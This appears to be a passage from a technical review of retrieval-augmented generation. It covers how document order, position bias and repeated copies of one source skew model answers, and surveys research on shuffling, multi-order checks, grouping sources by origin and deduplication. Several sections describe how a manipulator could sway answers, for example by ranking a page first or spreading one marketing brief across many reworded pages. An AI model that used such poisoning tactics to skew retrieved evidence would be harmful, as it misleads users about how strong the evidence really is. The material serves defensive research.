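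These percentages exaggerate how often a user would notice a problem, because they measure whether reordering can produce an error, and a user sees only one order. The model may also get some of the questions wrong in most orders. In the same paper, shuffling the documents lowered average accuracy by only 0.3 to 5.7 points across seven methods for making models more robust. This is much closer to what Cuconasu and colleagues found, and suggests that order affects the reliability of a single answer far more than a system's overall score.

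The two papers differ on which order is best. Best-first order was more accurate than shuffled order in every comparison by Zhang and colleagues. In the table from Cuconasu and colleagues, it had the lowest accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in seven of the eight sets of results, although the differences were small. The position of the question may explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put the question before the documents, so best-first order placed the best document next to it, whereas Cuconasu and colleagues put the question at the end, next to the lowest-ranked document. Neither paper tested this explanation, but a designer who uses ranked order could easily try the question in both positions.

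### Position inside a document

Order also matters during retrieval, because many retrievers favour pages that give the answer early. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) groups questions by where the answer appears in a passage and compares how well different models rank the right passage. The scores below, out of 100, are higher when that passage is nearer the top of the first ten results. The first two columns of scores use passages averaging 117 words, and the last two use pages of 500 to 1,024 words.

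| Model | Short passage, answer in first 100 characters | Short passage, answer after 500 characters | Long page, answer in first third | Long page, answer in last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 76.6 | 79.5 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 85.2 | 71.1 | 86.1 | 82.1 |
| bge-m3 (embeddings) | 84.5 | 74.6 | 88.6 | 80.4 |
| NV-embed-v2 (embeddings) | 93.0 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
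| ColBERTv2 (one embedding per word piece) | 91.9 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 64.3 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 (reranker) | 93.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

Most embedding models become less accurate the later the answer appears in the text, though NV-embed-v2 is nearly unaffected. Keyword search is stable because it counts matching words wherever they occur. Splitting pages into passages doesn't remove the bias, which is clear even in passages of about 117 words.

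In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) moved the same answer sentence to different places in a document and left the rest of the text unchanged. For 250 questions, the embedding retrievers they tested consistently scored the document highest when the sentence came first. Because each question stayed the same, this result can't be due to differences between questions about the opening of a page and questions about its end.

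They also found that retrievers favour short documents, exact matches with the question's wording, and repeated names. When a document combined these features but did not contain the answer, even the best retrievers chose the document that did less than 10% of the time. Given documents that exploited these biases, the generator performed 34% worse than with no documents.

These preferences favor press coverage and advertising. A press release puts its finding in the headline, while the abstract of a failed replication usually describes the method first and reports "no effect" near the end. A manipulator can easily copy the press release's structure. If the system passes documents to the generator in ranked order, a page that ranks first may also gain from appearing first in the input.

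A reranker corrects much of this bias because it processes the question and the passage together. The model must run once for every candidate, so a pool of 100 passages requires 100 runs. A reranker also cannot recover a page that the retriever left out of the pool. Adding keyword search helps retrieve such pages, since it finds answers late in a page about as well as early ones.

### Best-first and random order

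Best-first order needs no extra computation and always produces the same input from the same documents. But people who want to influence answers already work to raise their pages' rank, and a manipulator whose page ranks highest gets any advantage of being placed first every time someone asks the question.

Random order removes that certainty. Each of five documents has a one-in-five chance of coming first, so over many answers every document gets the same average benefit from its position. Naphade recommends random order for this reason. It needs no extra model calls. Cuconasu and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues found a loss of a few points.

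Shuffling gives every document an equal chance of appearing in each position, but a manipulator may control several documents. Someone who controls four of the five will still have one in first place 80% of the time. A designer therefore has to deal with copies before shuffling.

Shuffling also makes individual answers less repeatable. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the caffeine question whenever a supporting document comes first and "no" whenever an opposing one does. Ranked order gives everyone the same answer, though it may be slanted. If the documents are shuffled, two people who ask the same question a minute apart may get opposite answers without knowing that the order decided them. The average over all users is fairer, but each user sees only one answer. Shuffling also makes errors harder to reproduce and investigate.

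Logging the shuffled order used for each answer lets staff reproduce an error without making the order predictable. A designer can also restore repeatability by calculating the shuffle from the question's text, so that the same question and documents always produce the same order. This is less safe because a manipulator can test the system and revise a page until the result is favourable.

### Running several orders

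A system can also detect the effect of order by asking the question more than once. Take the caffeine question with one supporting document, from Neuroscience News, and one opposing document, Perry's paper:

1. The system asks the question with Neuroscience News first.
2. It asks again with Perry first.
3. If the answers agree, it gives that answer. If they differ, it reports that the sources disagree and describes what each one found.

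An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the content of the two documents gives "yes" log-odds of 0.1, and first place adds 0.3 to whichever side holds it. With Neuroscience News first, the log-odds are 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, or a 60% probability of "yes". With Perry first, they are 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, or 45%. A system that used only one order would answer "yes" or "no" depending on which order it used. Averaging the two log-odds gives 0.1 again, because the first-place advantage cancels out if it is the same size for both documents.

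Testing a yes-or-no question with the documents in two different orders takes two model calls instead of one, plus a third to describe the disagreement when the answers differ. If order changed 10% of answers, the average would be 2.1 calls per question. Longer answers need another call to judge whether they agree. The system can make the first two calls at the same time, so users wait little longer, but the cost of processing the documents doubles.

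With more documents, the designer must choose which orders to run:

| Documents | Ranked order and its reverse | Every rotation | Every possible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 calls | 2 calls | 2 calls |
| 3 | 2 calls | 3 calls | 6 calls |
| 5 | 2 calls | 5 calls | 120 calls |
| 10 | 2 calls | 10 calls | 3,628,800 calls |

Testing the documents in ranked order and in reverse puts every pair in both relative orders, but documents near the middle stay near the middle. A rotation moves the first document to the end and shifts the others up one position, so a full set of rotations puts each document in every position once. Testing every possible order is practical only for two or three documents.

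Averaging over document orders may improve accuracy only slightly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, tested averaging over orders when a model had to choose the better of two responses. Compared with a single random order, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 65.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 60.9% to 61.3% for Qwen 1.5 7B. The greater benefit for a RAG system is knowing which answers depend on order. An answer that stays the same across orders can still be wrong, since every order may produce "yes" when four of five documents repeat the Borota result.

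### Making the model ignore order

Wang and colleagues propose changing the model's calculations so that document order cannot affect the answer. They trace position bias to two parts of a standard language model, causal attention and position encoding. Causal attention processes each word using earlier words but not later ones, so the first document influences how the model processes the second but not the reverse. Position encoding marks where each word stands and, in its most common form, favours nearby text. Their experiments suggest that causal attention generally favours distant text, which would help explain why models tend to favour both the beginning and end of an input.

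Their 2024 method, PINE, changes both parts without any training:

1. It lets every document draw on every other document, while words inside each document keep their normal order.
2. It calculates how relevant the documents are to one another, and to each later word, without using their positions.
3. It assigns new positions from those scores, placing more relevant documents closer to the text that the model is processing.

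None of these steps uses the original order, so the output is the same for every arrangement of the documents, as Wang and colleagues prove. In tests with Llama 3 70B, accuracy was 1.2 points higher than with normal processing for 10 documents and 2.0 points lower for 20, averaged over different positions of the correct document. PINE took about twice as long as normal processing when comparing two texts and about eight times as long with 20 documents, though the researchers had not optimised their code for speed. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so designers who use a commercial model through an ordinary interface cannot use it. PINE addresses only order, so five copies of a claim still enter the input as five documents.

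### Training on shuffled documents

Training moves most of the cost to before the system goes into use. Mo, Su and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to use relevance scores alongside the documents, and compared three document orders during training. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, on five question sets:

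| Order during training | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 35.4 | 52.6 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 22.1 |
| Reversed | 36.4 | 53.7 | 21.5 | 27.9 | 23.0 |
| Shuffled | 37.4 | 54.6 | 24.6 | 28.4 | 23.3 |

Shuffling gave the best score on every set, 1.3 to 8.1 points above ranked order. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, where reversing the documents did nearly as well. Mo and colleagues suggest that reversal helps because it puts the best documents next to the question, which fits the explanation above for the disagreement about best-first order. They measured accuracy, not how often the trained model still changes its answer when the order changes.

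Stable-RAG directly trains a model to give consistent answers across document orders. For each training question, Zhang and colleagues run the model on all 120 orders of five documents and group the runs by the model's internal state just before it answers. They generate one answer per group, then train the model to prefer correct answers over wrong ones, and to say "I don't know" when the documents don't contain the answer. Grouping avoids generating 120 answers per question, but the model must still process every order, so 10,000 training questions require 1.2 million runs. The method also needs questions with known answers and a model whose weights the designer can change.

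After training, each answer takes a single call. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 52.3%, but much of its sensitivity to order remained. With the correct document fixed first, reordering the others still produced wrong answers on 28.3% of questions, down from 50.8%. With it fixed fifth, the share fell only from 84.4% to 73.0%. Where mistakes would be serious, a designer would still need to run a model trained this way a second time, with the documents in another order, before trusting its answer.

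## The theory of counting sources that share an origin, and its first tests

Controlling the order of documents does not correct for repetition. To correct for it, a designer needs to use probability to work out how much a repeated report should count, and needs to know which documents repeat one another, which depends on where they came from.

### What a copy is worth

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone reads a document, and that a source is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent source that supports the claim then multiplies the odds by 3, and each one that opposes it divides them by 3:

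odds after = odds before × 3^(supporting origins − opposing origins)

Three independent supporting sources raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. Three copies of one source raise them only to 3 to 1, or 75%, because the second and third copies would exist whether or not the claim was true. Counting errors in either direction can be large:

| Evidence | Mistake | Correct odds | Odds after the mistake |
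|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one source | Counted separately (false split) | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| Three copies against one independent opposing source | Counted separately (false split) | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Three independent sources | Counted as one (false merge) | 27 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Three independent sources against one independent opposing source | Counted as one (false merge) | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

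In the caffeine example, there were four articles about the Borota experiment and one failed replication. If each experiment changes the odds by a factor of 3, the correct odds are even, but counting the articles separately gives 27 to 1 in favour of caffeine. Adding the replication by Aust and Stahl should bring the correct odds to 1 to 3. A system that merged the two replications because they report the same result would leave the odds even.

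### Reports that are partly dependent

Many documents are only partly independent of one another. A journalist who writes up a press release may also call another scientist, and two experiments from one laboratory may share a faulty instrument. A second report of this kind adds some evidence, but less than a fully independent one would.

Shao and colleagues calculated how much less reports from the same source should count in the problems they gave to models, which had three reports from each of two sources. They define dependence as the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. They also calculated how far the final probability would be from the correct one using three simple rules. The errors below are average squared differences, so 0.0447 corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

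| Dependence | Value of second and third agreeing reports | Error if every report counts | Error if only the first report from each source counts | Error if each source gets one vote, decided by its majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 and 0.18 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 and 0.03 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

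Keeping one report per source is exactly right for pure copies, but when dependence is weak it does more harm than counting every report. The majority rule does better than keeping the first report because it uses all three when they disagree. A designer who groups documents should therefore combine the documents in each group rather than keep only the top-ranked page.

The same study shows the risk of putting the simple rule in a prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which already weighted the reports almost perfectly, always followed an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. When the reports were independent, this raised their error from almost nothing to 0.044. Claude Haiku 5.5, which counts dependent reports too heavily, improved by 0.030 when the reports were fully dependent and got worse by about as much when they were independent. A softer note, that copies add nothing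 but other reports from the same source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models. However, it gave Haiku only a tenth of the stricter rule's benefit on fully dependent reports.

### Grouping documents before generation

Liu and colleagues propose counting separate origins before the generator receives any documents. They define two documents as sharing an origin for a given claim if their evidence for that claim comes from the same information-generating process. Suppose a newspaper article reports the Borota result and also includes the newspaper's own survey of how much coffee students drink. The article shares an origin with the press release for the claim about memory, but it is a separate source for a claim about students' coffee drinking. A document that draws on several origins for one claim must first be divided into parts or assigned a combined origin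 of its own.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. A separate process decides which documents share an origin for the claim in question.
2. The system puts those documents into one group.
3. Within each group it drops exact copies and keeps passages that add something.
4. Each group makes one contribution to the generator's input, with a fixed upper limit on its weight.

For the caffeine question, the system would collapse the reprints in Neuroscience News and SciTechDaily into one text. It would combine that text with details found only in the UC Irvine release or in Bushwick's article, such as the number of volunteers who enrolled, to make a single record of the Borota experiment. Perry's replication would form a second record. If the system did this to the whole candidate pool before choosing the top-k, the freed places could go to Aust and Stahl and to Sherman and colleagues.

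### What the mathematics guarantees

Liu and colleagues represent the grouped evidence as a collection of sets. If V(g) is the set of distinct passages in group g, then:

state = {V(1), V(2), V(3), …}

total evidence = a(V(1)) + a(V(2)) + a(V(3)) + …, where no term is larger than B in either direction

The function *a* turns a group's content into a weight, and B is the upper limit on that weight. The outer collection keeps groups separate even when their content is identical, so two laboratories that publish the same sentence still count twice. The inner sets ignore repetition, so a second copy within a group has no effect.

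Their main theorem concerns any method of preparing grouped evidence that ignores document order, the arbitrary names of groups, and exact copies within a group. Every such method can use only the information in this state, and one that preserves all other information must let someone reconstruct the whole state from its output. A manipulator therefore gains nothing by adding exact copies of a page, provided the system puts them in the right group. A reworded page may count as new content and lengthen the group's record, but it cannot create another record.

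The guarantee covers only the input, not the model's response. A prompt must also list the groups in some order, and if it follows the retriever's ranking, it no longer meets the theorem's conditions. Sorting the groups by a rule that depends only on their content would solve this, although a model might still favour whichever group came first.

Liu and colleagues prove that telling the model how many independent groups there are is not enough, because the conclusion can also depend on which passages belong together. An invented example has four passages: "caffeine improved memory", "caffeine had no effect", "the trial had 40 participants" and "the trial had 4,000 participants". If the positive result belongs with the small trial and the null result with the large one, the evidence is against caffeine. Swapping the trial sizes makes it favour caffeine, although the text is the same and there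 are still two groups of two passages. In the worst case, regrouping like this moves the total from +2B to −2B.

Mistakes in grouping carry over into the total, but only up to a limit:

change in total evidence ≤ B × D

Here D is the number of content sets left unmatched when the two groupings are compared. Suppose the four Borota articles were identical reprints and the system failed to group them. The correct state would contain their text once and the mistaken state would contain it four times, so D would be 3. In the earlier example, each origin multiplied the odds by 3, so three extra origins turned even odds into 27 to 1.

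If the correct evidence favours one side by more than this limit, and the decision depends directly on the total, the mistake cannot reverse the answer. With only five documents, the margin will rarely be that large, because wrongly splitting four documents into separate groups can shift the total by 3B, while two correctly formed groups add up to at most 2B. The bound is more useful for showing that a few grouping errors can decide a close question than for guaranteeing a correct answer.

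Liu and colleagues also prove that software can perfectly identify which sources share an origin from text alone only where identical text always implies identical origins. For example, two blogs might each contain the sentence "I took caffeine after studying and remembered more." Two people may have written them, or one person may run both. The text is the same in either case, so no method that uses only the text can be right in both. Text similarity still helps in ordinary cases, but a designer who wants to catch a deliberate campaign needs information from outside the text.

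### Splitting and merging with the words held fixed

Liu and colleagues tested whether grouping affects real models by changing the boundaries between records without changing the words. They used 66 debatable claims with evidence that people had sorted, and 138 contested questions with web pages. For a false split, they took four 40-word passages from one document and presented them either as one 160-word record or as four records. For a false merge, they took four passages from four different documents and did the same. They then measured what share of the model's combined probability for "Yes" and "No" went to the answer those passages favoured.

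The table shows the effect in percentage points, with the sorted claims first and the web questions second:

| Model | Influence gained by a false split | Influence lost by a false merge | False split, matched layout | False merge, matched layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4 / 25.2 | 25.2 / 24.7 | 5.9 / 8.3 | 11.3 / 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6 / 24.4 | 31.8 / 31.6 | 1.2 / 10.0 | 7.5 / 13.3 |
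| Phi-4-mini | 14.5 / 10.3 | 9.1 / 10.1 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 / 25.2 | 31.2 / 26.7 | 6.5 / 3.2 | 2.3 / 1.5 |

False splits added between 10.3 and 32.7 points of influence, and false merges removed between 9.1 and 31.8. The two effects are similar in size because the models gave four records more weight than one in much the same way whether the passages came from one document or from four.

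Four records also need more headings and separators than one, which adds 43 to 63 tokens to the prompt. The matched layout in the last two columns removes this difference by giving both versions six labelled slots and the same length, with the 160 words filling either one slot or four. The effect stayed positive in all 16 comparisons and was clearly above zero in 12, but it was always less than half its original size. Much of the original effect therefore seems to come from the headings and separators, so a system that prints a new heading for every passage may be giving weight to the headings.

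Keeping a group's complementary content also increased its influence, by 2.9 to 29.8 points when a record included all four passages from a document instead of only one. Someone who controls a group can still gain influence by supplying more material, up to the length the designer allows.

In a related test, the same four models saw one document for one side and two for the other. Repeating the single document four times made the models choose its side 9 to 49 points more often. Replacing the copies with four different documents added only another 0.4 to 16.3 points, so real corroboration had some extra effect, but far less than repetition. Copying also affected written answers, shifting the opening "Yes" or "No" by 16 to 21 points in the attacker's favour in three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters.

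Labelling the copies and telling the models to count each origin once reduced the effect by only 11 points at most, and slightly increased it in three of eight comparisons. Another test suggests why. Given a prompt that spelled out which records came from which origin, three small models correctly judged whether two records shared an origin only 50% to 59% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. When the researchers supplied the finished count in abstract form, the models picked the side with more origins 75% to 100% of the time, but this fell to between 53% and 57% when the actual facts appeared beside the same count. For models of this size, software outside the model has to do the counting and then change the model's input.

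Larger models may similarly identify related sources without weighing them correctly. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests language models on medical claims and finds that they give too much credit to several reports of one trial. It tests identifying related reports and weighing the evidence as separate tasks, and models that succeed at the first can still fail at the second.

### A simulated marketing campaign

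The passages in those tests were not written to deceive, so Liu and colleagues invented 48 pairs of competing products to match manipulation more closely. In the campaign condition, four 40-word texts in different genres restated the same three facts from one marketing brief. In the independent condition, the four texts reported separate findings from a laboratory, a user panel, an endurance test and service records. They again used the matched layout and compared four filled slots with one, in two document orders.

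A positive number in the campaign columns measures the influence a campaign gains when a system fails to group its pages. In the independent columns, it measures the real support a system loses by merging separate findings.

| Model | Campaign, average | Campaign, original / reversed order | Independent, average | Independent, original / reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 | +16.8 / +20.1 | −4.2 | +41.4 / −49.9 |
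| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 | −14.0 / +33.3 | +5.4 | +11.0 / −0.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 | +18.0 / +36.9 | +15.7 | +19.2 / +12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | −8.9 / 0.0 | +3.0 | +6.0 / 0.0 |

Three of the four models gave the campaign more weight when its one brief was spread over four records, even though no text was a copy of another. Mistral-7B gave it slightly less weight in that case. Qwen3-8B, one of the three, showed the opposite pattern for the independent findings, giving them more weight on average when they were merged than when they were separate.

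That last average is hard to interpret, because it combines a gain of 41 points in one document order with a loss of 50 in the other. The effect on Qwen3-4B also changed sign on the campaign texts when the order changed. Only Phi-4-mini's results moved in the expected direction in every case. A designer who tested grouping with one order could easily conclude that it works very well or that it backfires. The test should use several orders, on the model that the system will run.

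The case for correct grouping as a way to account for evidence still stands, but these findings limit what a designer can promise. Grouping guarantees that a campaign gets only one record, but with models this unstable, that record may have as much influence as four would have, or more. Liu and colleagues tested models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and in most of the tests the models chose between two fixed answers. Stronger models may well respond more consistently.

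### Finding copies from their text

In all of these experiments the researchers already knew the correct groups. A working system has to estimate them, and the cheapest method is to compare texts. Exact hashing gives each text a short code, so that identical texts get identical codes. MinHash tolerates small edits by estimating what share of their short word sequences two documents have in common:

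overlap = sequences in both documents ÷ sequences in either document

Liu and colleagues tried both methods on the campaign texts. Both kept the independent findings apart, but neither grouped any campaign correctly, because the four versions shared too little wording. Sentence embeddings, which compare meaning, grouped every campaign and every independent set correctly. But the researchers had built the texts from deliberately regular templates, so the perfect score shows only that the approach can work.

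News articles are a harder test. Metales and colleagues ran MinHash on 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many copies had no match in it. The method found 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited as a newspaper might, removing the agency credit and cutting the last third or so, but none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced.

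MinHash also made false merges. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, 27 had nothing in common except boilerplate such as login pages and report templates. First deleting any line that occurs in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%, but missed 7 real ones. Any system that indexes web pages can do this with little compute.

Embeddings find rewrites, but they can also make independent reports look like rewrites. Metales and colleagues found that when two reporters cover the same event independently, embedding models rate their articles nearly as similar as a rewrite and its original. A loose similarity threshold would count the two reporters as one source, and the system would lose corroboration it needs. For the caffeine question, it could also merge Perry's paper with Aust and Stahl's.

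The researchers also tested for a shared origin by measuring how many of the people, places and organisations in a later article were missing from an earlier one. A rewrite rarely adds new names, whereas an independent report usually does. Given one machine rewrite and one independent report, this test ranked the rewrite as the likelier copy about 98% of the time. The best embedding model and a simple comparison of word frequencies did about as well. However, the test recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had derived from a shared source. Journalists' rewrites are evidently messier than those of a language model told to keep every fact and name.

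Metales and colleagues combined the two detectors and showed models only one report from each detected group, which helped even though detection was imperfect. Without this grouping, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims inserted into 15,084 real articles. Grouping cut that to 9% for straight copies and 14% for rewrites. When the rewrites also contained invented details, which make a copy look like fresh reporting, phi4 still accepted 34%. Grouping also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. The problem of outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately remains unsolved.

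### Links, bylines, dates and study numbers

Information around the text can show an article's origin when the wording doesn't. An article that links to the Johns Hopkins release as its only evidence probably depends on it. A byline or agency credit can identify a wire story. A list of who owns each outlet would also help, because of the 123 genuine copies in the labelled news sample, 52 were wire stories and 40 were articles shared between outlets with the same owner.

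Dates help show who copied whom. In the larger groups of news copies, 98% of the articles closely matched the earliest one, which often appeared on the site of a news agency or one of its clients. But newspapers often remove the credit line when they edit a wire story, and a manipulator can invent bylines, backdate pages and leave out links. Dates, bylines, credit lines and links are therefore better evidence that documents share an origin than that they are independent.

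Some fields have more reliable records. Medical reviewers treat the study, not the article, as the unit of evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* describes the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide for medical reviews, as requiring reviewers to link all reports of one study and keep the useful information from each. This is the same principle as grouping with complementary content. An existing tool uses metadata from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to cluster articles that probably report the same registered trial.

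A language model can also judge whether sources share an origin if it has a clear definition. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for this. Reposts, articles based on one press release, and paraphrases without new fact-gathering count as one origin. Separate interviews, experiments or datasets count as different origins, even when they concern the same event. The model can apply the definition only to what the pages disclose, so the limit that Liu and colleagues proved still applies.

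### Shared errors as a sign of copying

Database researchers studied this problem well before language models existed. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) addresses how to find the true value of a fact when many websites disagree and some copy from others. Its central idea is that shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Careful sources will agree on the right answer without any contact because there is usually only one, but there are many possible wrong answers, so two sources that make the same mistakes probably got them by copying. If two articles gave the caffeine dose as 20 mg instead of 200 mg, we could reasonably guess that they shared an origin.

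In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five. The third gets three wrong, the fourth copies it exactly, and the fifth copies it and adds another error. A simple majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers.

Dong and colleagues calculate the odds that two sources are dependent by multiplying the starting odds by one factor for every fact on which both give a value. With the settings they used for real data, the factors work out as follows:

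| What the two sources give | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| The same true value | × 1.2 |
| The same false value | × 400 |
| Different values | ÷ 5 |

Under these settings, sources are wrong 20% of the time, each fact has 100 possible false values, and copiers copy 80% of what they publish. The odds of copying start at 1 to 4. The first two sources in the example share three true values and differ on two, so the odds fall to about 1 to 58. The third and fourth share two true values and three false ones, which raises the odds above 20 million to 1.

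The calculation requires knowing which values are false, which is what the system is trying to discover. The method therefore estimates who copies whom, reduces the votes of likely copiers, picks the most probable values, and repeats. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, stress that the calculation has to account for copying from the first round. Otherwise a much-copied source wins the early votes, its errors appear true, and the evidence of copying disappears.

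A copier keeps part of its vote because it may have checked or added some facts itself. If a source copies 80% of its values from one other source, its vote counts as 0.2. This is a rough version of the partial credit in Shao and colleagues' calculations.

The method had to use listings from 877 online bookstores to identify who wrote computer science books. Majority voting was right for 71 of 100 books checked against their covers. Accounting only for each store's accuracy raised that to 79, and accounting only for copying raised it to 83. The full method, which also recognised similar spellings, reached 89. It took about 200 seconds on a 2009 computer, compared with 0.2 seconds for voting. The stores that others copied most were not especially reliable, and a vote among ten of them was right only 58% of the time, so being copied is evidently a poor measure of quality.

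The method needs sources that cover many of the same facts. Only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores had at least ten books in common. Five pages retrieved for one question overlap far less, so a RAG designer would have to compare publishers over the whole collection in advance and store the results. That could work for product specifications or company data. It suits contested questions less well, because people don't agree on which interpretations are false, so a shared interpretation can't be counted as a shared error.

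Dong and colleagues also tested the method against falsifiers in a simulation with 25 other sources. Crude copiers failed even when 1,000 of them gave the same false value. Falsifiers who copied only half their material and filled in the rest at random looked independent, and six were enough to make the method accept one false value. When the original falsifier was right about everything except the target and the others copied 80% of its material, four were enough. Falsifying five facts this way took more than 700 falsifiers. The method is therefore weakest against someone who publishes mostly accurate pages and lies about one thing, as a seller with one product to promote might do.

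### From estimated origins to a weight

Rahadi's position paper *Counting copies as evidence* (August 2026) applies this line of work to RAG. According to Liu and colleagues, it proposes estimating a graph of which documents derive from which, calculating an effective number of independent pieces of evidence, and discounting clusters of copies when combining answers. It also proposes checking whether repetition has inflated confidence.

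A standard formula, which Shao and colleagues cite from earlier work on combining forecasts, shows what an effective number can look like. If k sources have errors of equal size with correlation ρ, then:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Four documents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6 independent ones, and four exact copies count as one. This number is easy to log or show to users, and a system could use it to warn that an answer rests on little evidence. It should accompany the grouped content rather than replace it, because two groupings with the same count can support opposite answers. The correlation is also hard to estimate for web pages.

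A designer also cannot safely choose a grouping method by which one gives the best predictions. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) applies similar theory to robots that combine several views of a scene. It found that some false splits improved standard prediction scores but made the system worse at ranking which predictions to trust. A better check is to have people trace the origins of a sample of documents, then count false splits and false merges separately.

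## Retrieval experiments on removing duplicates and diversifying results

Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers only copies that the system has already grouped correctly. Most working systems use simpler methods that delete texts that look alike or choose results that differ from one another, without considering where the texts came from. Retrieval experiments can show whether these methods bring the needed passages into the top-k results, but they seldom show whether the answer was fair to both sides.

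The amount of duplication varies by collection. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) broke documents into single facts and measured the share that also appeared in another passage. It was 63.2% in American company filings, 49.7% in patents, 25.1% in the US legal code and 1.4% in Wikipedia. Researchers often test retrieval on collections like Wikipedia, so their results may understate how much removing duplicates would help a company that searches its own files.

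### Exact copies

Exact hashing finds only identical texts, so it catches the fewest duplicates, but it also needs the least computation. A designer can run it at indexing to remove reprints, and again on the passages retrieved for each question, because a system that combines keyword and embedding search often gets the same passage from both.

In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Schelpe (2026) used hashing to remove exact duplicates. This cut 0.16% of the text in 22.2 million benchmark passages and 24% in a small collection built to resemble company files, which included successive revisions of the same pages. The check takes less than a millisecond per question. Schelpe works for Corbenic AI and used an in-house deduplication engine, but a single line of Python gives the same result.

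Removing exact copies rarely changed the answers. Even when hashing cut the retrieved text by 72%, four commercial models gave a materially different answer on fewer than 5% of questions. This fits the finding by Ross and colleagues that copies add little when a model only has to find a fact, but it is weak evidence about how models answer contested questions.

Exact hashing detects only identical passages, so it misses copies that differ by one character and overlapping passages from the same page.

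### Near-copies with MinHash

MinHash estimates the overlap between two documents, the share of their word sequences that they have in common. It works in three steps:

1. Software breaks each document into overlapping word sequences, typically of five words.
2. It converts the sequences to numbers with many different hash functions and keeps the smallest number from each. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their overlap.
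3. It divides these numbers into bands and treats two documents as a possible match if every number in at least one band agrees.

If two documents have an overlap of s, and there are r bands of b numbers each, then:

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

*SEDD* (2025) describes a standard setup with 16 bands of 8 numbers. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) used 450 bands of 20. Both aim to catch pairs with an overlap of at least 80%, and the formula gives these chances of a match:

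| Overlap between two documents | 16 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 24% | 2% |
| 70% | 61% | 30% |
| 80% | 95% | 99.5% |

The larger setup separates copies from other documents more sharply but stores about 70 times as many numbers per document. A designer using the smaller setup can compute the true overlap of each possible match before deleting anything.

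MinHash normally runs during indexing because it compares documents across the whole collection. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues used a closely related method on 30 million web pages from 1996. It took about 10.5 days of processor time and avoided the roughly one quadrillion comparisons needed to check every pair. The method grouped 12.3 million of the pages into clusters of similar or identical content.

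*Ragnarök* (2024) describes the same kind of cleaning, which removed 8.35% of the documents from a RAG competition's test collection. The organisers then split the remaining documents into overlapping passages, which reintroduced some repetition. A designer who removes duplicates before splitting documents may therefore need to check for them again afterwards.

Overlap also misses a copy inside a longer page. Suppose a press release has 400 word sequences and a news site reprints all of it within an article that has 2,000. The overlap is 400 ÷ 2,000, or 20%, far below the usual threshold. Broder and colleagues also measured containment, the share of one document's sequences that appear in the other, which is 100% for the press release.

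### Similarity thresholds for embeddings

A filter based on embeddings can catch some reworded duplicates by dropping any passage whose cosine similarity to one already kept exceeds a threshold. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (Le Huy, Nguyen and Dang, 2026) compared several filters on 2,067 Wikipedia passages, split in 18 different ways. The paper's own method, CACD, uses embeddings to find the most similar passages and then a second model to process each pair together. In this study, recall measures how much of the text needed for an answer the system retrieved.

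| Filter | Passages removed | Recall | Time to index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71.4% | 32 seconds |
| Exact hashing | 0.6% | 71.5% | 32 seconds |
| MinHash, threshold 0.8 | 0.9% | 71.5% | 51 seconds |
| Embeddings, threshold 0.8 | 8.4% | 71.2% | 357 seconds |
| CACD | 9.8% | 70.0% | 51 seconds |

The embedding filter removed about ten times as many passages as MinHash with little loss of recall, but nobody checked how many of those passages were duplicates. The filter's 357-second runtime is probably due to how the researchers built it, because CACD also compares embeddings and took only 51 seconds.

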